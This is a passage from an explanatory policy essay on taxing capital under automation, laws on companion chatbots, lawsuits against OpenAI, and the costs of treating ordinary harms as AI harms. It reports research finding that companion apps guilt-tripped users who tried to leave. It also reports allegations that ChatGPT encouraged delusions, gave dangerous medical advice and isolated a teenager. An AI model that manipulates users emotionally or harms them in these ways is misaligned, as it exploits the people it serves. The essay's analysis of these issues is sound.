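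Waiting until full automation arrives could make the tax much harder to introduce. Trammell and Patel compare two countries that start with equal amounts of capital. The first then raises its tax, so investors put all their new money into the second. If capital earns 5% a year, the second country has twice as much capital as the first after about a decade. If capital earns 100%, this takes no more than a year.

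Governments can still pressure tax havens. The United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30% tax on American payments to banks that failed to report their American customers. But if one country attracted most of the world's self-reproducing machines, it might become too powerful to threaten. Governments may therefore need to agree on a capital tax before full automation, even if they should wait until afterwards to impose a high one.

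Some other taxes depend less on getting the date right. A tax on land and natural resources does not reduce the supply of either, but natural resources earn too small a share of global income for the tax to raise much. Trammell and Patel think taxing large inheritances would discourage saving less than taxing the living. People would have spent about half of what they leave if they had lived longer. Albrecht points out that, as long as labour still matters, governments can also subsidise wages and expect education to pay off.

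### Companion chatbots

Harm from a companion chatbot can come from a specific design choice. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps responded to more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments, replies like these kept people chatting for longer. The developer can remove these replies, and a regulator can compare the app with and without them. Software that displaces a paralegal usually has no such defect to remove, because it displaces the paralegal by doing the work well.

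New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours during a conversation that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for dealing with suicide and self-harm. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If they know a user is a minor, they must suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue.

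Both laws presuppose a mechanism that television lacked, the ability to respond to a user who mentions suicide. They deal mainly with self-harm and with people mistaking a machine for a person. Isolation is a secondary matter at most, though taking a break might prompt a teenager to look for company. An earlier version of the Californian bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep users coming back. Legislators removed this restriction, which bears more directly on isolation.

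The states' lawsuits also focus on other harms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general had sued the company, four months after Florida did. They accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says its protections for younger users are the best in the industry. Some private lawsuits do allege that isolation was a step towards self-harm. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT drew him away from his family.

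Proving one of these harms would not prove the others. In a case about suicide or delusion, lawyers can examine the conversations message by message, although they still have to argue about what the person would have done without the chatbot. The experimental evidence on isolation is a set of small average differences between groups, and a transcript can't show whether a user would otherwise have phoned a friend.

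Trials that find no effect on loneliness don't rule out rare but serious harm. If one user in 10,000 suffered such harm, a trial of 183 people would have less than a 2% chance of including one of them.

Rules for companion chatbots would also do little to reduce the kind of isolation for which there is the best experimental evidence, which comes from people who used ChatGPT mostly for practical tasks. Someone who asks it for a recipe already knows that it isn't human, and reminding them is unlikely to make them ask a relative instead.

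### The costs of mislabelling

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it would be "highly counterproductive" to recast existing risks as AI risks and prioritize AI-specific measures. They were writing about threats such as bioterrorism. Restricting access to dangerous materials works whether a terrorist learned to use them from a chatbot or a website, so they see no reason to treat bioterrorism as a risk of AI in particular.

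The warning applies well to lost jobs. Suppose two clerks lose identical jobs, one to a chatbot and the other to an office abroad. A fund for workers displaced by AI would help only the first, although both need help equally. Employers and workers would have a reason to blame AI for every dismissal if taxpayers financed the fund, but employers would have a reason to deny that AI was involved if they had to contribute according to the number of workers they had displaced.

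Narayanan and Kapoor would be glad if worries about AI-assisted attacks led governments to spend more on long-neglected defences, such as pandemic prevention. Worries about AI could similarly persuade a legislature to extend unemployment benefits to first-time jobseekers, whether or not AI had kept them out of work.

Existing institutions may fail to cope even with a familiar kind of harm. Schneier and Sanders favour general reforms, but they argue that today's political and economic systems were "never designed to manage widespread computation, let alone automated cognition". Most American states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks, which makes sense if people can soon find other work. If AI removed jobs faster than people could retrain, that limit would leave them without support.

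Public finances could also fail just as more people needed help. If wages make up 60% of national income and the government taxes them at 30%, it collects 18% of national income. If wages fell to 30% of national income, the same tax rate would raise only 9%, and the government would have to tax wages at 60% to collect 18% again.

Governments can guard against both errors by tying help to the size of a harm instead of its cause. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high, whatever the cause. A similar rule could extend benefits when displaced workers take longer to find work.

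Several years of strong growth in investment and output per worker, but not in real pay, would be a better trigger for a capital tax than a fall in labour's share of income. Labour's share can fall a long way while workers still gain from investment, and a high tax would then reduce their wages. Weak pay growth could still have another cause, such as employers gaining more power over wages, so a government would need to check whether investment had stopped raising the value of people's work.
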